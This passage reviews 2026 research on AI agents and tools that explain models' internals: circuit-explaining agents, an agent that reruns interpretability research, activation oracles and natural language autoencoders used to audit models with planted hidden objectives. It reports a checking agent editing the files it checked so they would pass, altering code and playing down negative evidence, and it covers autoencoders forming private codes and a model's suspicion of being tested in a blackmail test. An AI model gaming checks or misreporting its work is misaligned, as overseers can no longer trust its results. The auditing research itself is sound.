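Memorisation is less of a problem if the right answers have never been discussed in print. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a network, and further training makes its weights look more like an ordinary model's without changing what each component does. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In that network, an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task because agents might remember it.

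The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, for up to three attempts in all. It then gives each of the 163 components one of five role labels and a description, and says what the whole circuit does. Two language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and the lower score counted.

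| Model running HyVE | Correct role label | Description score | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for role labels overstate how well the explainers understand the components. Judging by the component counts, attention heads seem to always have one of two labels and MLPs one of the other three. If so, an explainer could get 64 per cent right without running any experiments, by giving each component the most common label for its type. Qwen's 67 per cent is hardly better, and its descriptions were poor. The descriptions and accounts of the task are more informative than the labels because they are harder to guess.

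Experiments helped here, as removing the testing stage cut the share of correct accounts of the task from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude. The share fell by a few points or less for the other two models. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came after that step. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often wrote code that crashed, while Claude's code usually ran but its tests were less thorough. Newer models may be better at both designing tests and writing code that runs.

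Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but no prescribed procedure. It described the circuit's task correctly as often as HyVE, 76.7 per cent of the time, but its accounts of individual components were worse. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the components, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. So even when nobody has published the answer, a correct account of the task doesn't show that an agent examined the network.

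The models ranked differently on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten component descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini's descriptions had scored highest on the small transformers. Gemini often treated a component whose output was correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to choose an explainer solely by its score on artificial networks.

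### Rerunning an agent's research

If a correct answer can come from memory or guesswork, someone has to check the experiments too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this, MechEvalAgent, which reads a research report, reruns the code and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an agent repeated published work, ten in which an agent explored an open question, and ten by human researchers.

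One of the agents repeated the Mary-and-John analysis and concluded that its results strongly supported the published account. But when it tested its circuit by leaving only that circuit active, GPT-2's preference for the right name fell to −4.2 per cent of its original strength, which means that the preference slightly reversed. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, an agent claimed to have found the components that matter when a model faces an unanswerable question, but removing them had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones.

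MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 per cent of its checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 others. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The human reviewers were also authors of the study, and only one reviewer assessed each project.

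In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files and tracking every change. The agent also sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun exactly, and played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. The people took an average of 2.2 hours per project and found 20 problems that the agent missed, including a figure that a report presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one.

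## Models trained to put another model's activations into words

Some explainers describe a target model's activations in words. They don't search over inputs, so they are not search agents, but auditing agents use them as tools. With these explainers, researchers can directly test whether an explanation comes from the target or from the explainer by training one of the two models on facts that the other wasn't trained on.

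These explainers take activations as input. An activation here is the whole list of numbers a language model has for one token after one layer, not the output of a single neuron.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Each oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of extra trainable weights. A researcher runs the target on some text, saves its activations at chosen tokens, and writes a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive. The question follows a row of placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's processing, each placeholder's own activation h becomes:

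h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the saved activation and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula scales v to the length of h and adds the result to h, so only the direction of v matters. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then v is scaled to (0, 5) and h′ is (3, 9). The oracle then processes the rest of the question and writes an answer.

Training requires questions with known answers, which the researchers got from text. Some questions concerned the target's instructions, for example whether it had to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions based on seven existing classification datasets. In a third task, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. The three tasks together had about a million examples, and training the oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

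In the audit tests, the oracles had to answer questions about things that weren't in the text. For one test, other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a model that secretly follows encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On three of the four audit tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only prompt the target.

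The oracle names the right word 21 per cent of the time and is wrong the rest of the time. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to express uncertainty, and it often answers when it has little evidence. The tool that succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one AuditBench target was an oracle of this kind.

### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs someone to ask the right question, and training it requires known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs neither. One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error:

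E[ ‖a − R(z)‖² ]

Here a is the activation, z is its description, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover a from z. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because the activation itself is what R(z) should match.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the open-model versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer under study. Šekrst and Geld point out that its activation after processing the description differs from the one it has to rebuild, so a final learned step converts the first into the second.

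Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs the activation perfectly. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the target, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore trained them first on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read each text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This alone brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. So the verbaliser first learned to imitate Claude's guesses, and its explanations kept Claude's style through later training.

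Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

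### Shortcuts that the rebuilding error permits

Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it explains anything. The verbaliser and reconstructor could therefore develop a private code, much as a feature selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. Some verbalisers took this shortcut in early runs without Claude's descriptions, producing increasingly garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

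Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for less obvious codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with the original descriptions, and the gap did not widen during training. This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against codes that rely on subject matter, because if mentioning a rabbit had come to stand for something else, the French version would still mention a rabbit and the reconstructor might still decode it.

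The verbaliser could also copy the target's input, since the same input would produce the same activation. Its descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, but they cannot reproduce the whole input because they are shorter than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts.

A description can also identify an activation without being true. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this result and Chalnev's view that it mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at sorting them into categories.

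Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, started some autoencoders from plausible descriptions and others from deliberately bad ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result: reconstruction was about equally accurate from different starting points, although the explanations differed in plausibility. Accurate reconstruction is therefore little evidence that a description is plausible, let alone true.

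In principle, the verbaliser can also leave out anything that is the same in every activation, because the reconstructor can learn to add it every time. This might make it hard to find a hidden objective that affected everything a model did.

### Does the explainer need the activations?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without special training, and LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the model to answer questions about activations. A common benchmark consists of questions about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. As a control, the researchers gave the same model the text and the question but no activations.

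With Llama, the control and LIT were each right 64 per cent of the time on average, and Patchscopes 38 per cent. With Ministral, the control reached 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method reads information held in the target model.

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from that text. This matched or beat LIT on four of six tasks. A verbaliser could also work by recovering the input text and answering from its own general knowledge.

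To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people and asked the verbaliser about those people. When the people's attributes fitted the social associations of their names, LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent after they shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero with made-up attributes. After the shuffle, the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned, so it had probably recovered each name from the activations and guessed the attributes from it.

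The researchers then trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful verbaliser would have had no facts to report, but LIT answered 12 to 45 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. It did no better when both models had been trained on the facts, averaging 24 per cent compared with 27 per cent when only the verbaliser had been. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so correct guesses account for part of both averages.

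Broader training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled attributes, which can't be guessed from the name. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for untrained open-weight models to about 14 per cent for full activation oracles, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. So the oracles recover some of what a target has learned, but miss most of it.

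### An oracle that learns not to report a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle reads a suspicious model worse if it trains on that model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers for every oracle. The table shows how well the oracles did on copies that had trained only on Taboo and gave hints freely.

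| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

In some of these tests, the target's reply hinted at the secret, so the oracle could have worked it out from the hint. That would raise all the scores but doesn't explain the differences between them. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between scores were smaller on those copies.

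General damage to the oracle doesn't explain the pattern either. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

Simple classifiers could still identify the missing word from one of the oracle's late layers, far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. The probability of the right word recovered most when the researchers removed the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 only. They note that their classifiers for the target's activations may detect a particular fine-tuned copy rather than the word itself, and the same could be true of the classifiers for the oracle. But the effect of removing the training from those layers supports the view that the information was present in the oracle and missing only from its output.

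The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the secret word because they were present throughout training but hardly ever helped to answer a question. An auditor could avoid this by using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, if one exists. Testing the oracle on a planted secret would also help, although an oracle that detects one word could still miss another.

### Confabulation

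Confabulation is a fluent explanation that the target's internal state does not support. Researchers can't directly check most claims about an internal state, so they check claims about the text the target has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that isn't in the passage.

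Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. Yet a judge that received only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

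A description can be useful even when most of it is unsupported, because a wrong detail of the right kind still helps the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, for example, naming the wrong king helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, so training rewards the verbaliser for it.

When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders.

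The measure also counts a claim as unsupported if it is true of the target but absent from the text. For example, little in the text suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker, but that claim led Anthropic to the faulty training data. The share of claims that are false about the target may therefore be well below 76 to 93 per cent.

Lek and colleagues argue that the rebuilding error fails to reward some true information. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without a description, the reconstructor might guess "right", with squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If the description says "horizontal", only right and left remain, but the errors for guessing "right" are then 0 and 4, which still average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, so the verbaliser gets no reward for the information.

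Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy could mean either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" in the description indicates "right". The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Target | Anthropic's release | Retrained with the rebuilding error | Flow-NLA |
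|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The judge's accuracy on questions about the text stayed within about one percentage point of the retrained version's. Flow-NLA therefore reduces confabulation with little loss of usefulness, but even in its best result, three in five claims lack support.

### Confidence scores

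An auditor could tolerate frequent errors if the explainer indicated which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of getting confidence scores from four oracles, using 6,000 Taboo questions for each combination of method and oracle. The oracles answered 17 to 65 per cent of the questions correctly.

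The simplest method, asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal on any of the four. For a target hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. The researchers instead asked the same question 20 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. By this measure, the right answer scored 75 per cent and the wrong one 10 per cent. Five known secret words were enough to tune this method.

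If the auditor can list the possible answers, calculating the probability that the oracle gives to each one works even better. This more than doubled accuracy in the best case, partly because it ruled out generic words such as "secret". But the method always picks something from the list, even if the real secret isn't on it, and auditors of a new model seldom have such a list.

An oracle can also be consistently wrong, so agreement among its repeated answers doesn't show that they are correct. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were often confident in a word other than the secret one, so 20 samples might well give the same wrong answer. Choosing which layer to read also requires test cases with known answers, because accuracy can depend heavily on the layer. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles was right 41 per cent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the target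 model's layers, but only 6 per cent of the time with activations from halfway through.

### Predicting how an edit changes behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a target model on prompts mostly from real conversations, and an agent picks out unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

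In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma-3-27B to misread a line of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11. It gave the top of the range as 9 or similar in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one reply in 30 had the error.

The researchers turned each such experiment into a prediction question, asking whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, where the rate had changed by at least 50 points or at most 15. A predictor model received the conversation and the question. In some runs, it could also consult one tool up to five times.

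The table gives the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

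No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target, with different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve how the predictor used each tool.

The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

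In one of the mistakes, a plausible description misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one, so it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

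The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that had an effect.

### Why the tools do better in audits

The audit results are much more favourable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents audit the Claude 3.5 Haiku model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this objective without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the faulty model, yet its descriptions still mentioned the planted objective, so constant background information doesn't always disappear. Reading a later layer, however, revealed only individual habits, not the objective. The autoencoder also raised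 the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the part containing the documents used to plant the objective, because they often found those documents almost immediately.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had similar success with Taboo models. They described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

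Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the evidence that planting a behaviour leaves behind. A secret word or an invented study is out of place in an ordinary conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts the conversation doesn't explain. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The predictor already has the prompt, so it needs information about which part matters. Success in an audit with planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain an ordinary mistake.

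Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their method mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that it is needed even for this. They described four behaviours from the autoencoder study to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The autoencoder's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the faulty translations as its first guess for the Russian replies in nine of ten attempts. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

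Asking the target itself doesn't give privileged access either, at least with current training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. They also trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well.

Anyone who can run the target can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool by making the edit, and a full investigation costs about $2. To keep the test meaningful, the researchers didn't let the predictors run experiments. Outside such a test, experiments can use a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the target's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended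 the line with a rhyme that fitted the edit. This result is much stronger evidence than the description alone that the description captured something the model was using.

Such tools would be most valuable for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their method indirectly on this question. When they made test prompts more realistic, or altered the model's activations to reduce its suspicion, the descriptions generally mentioned testing less often. But in a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion in fewer conversations than the model's own words did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion showed no sign of it.
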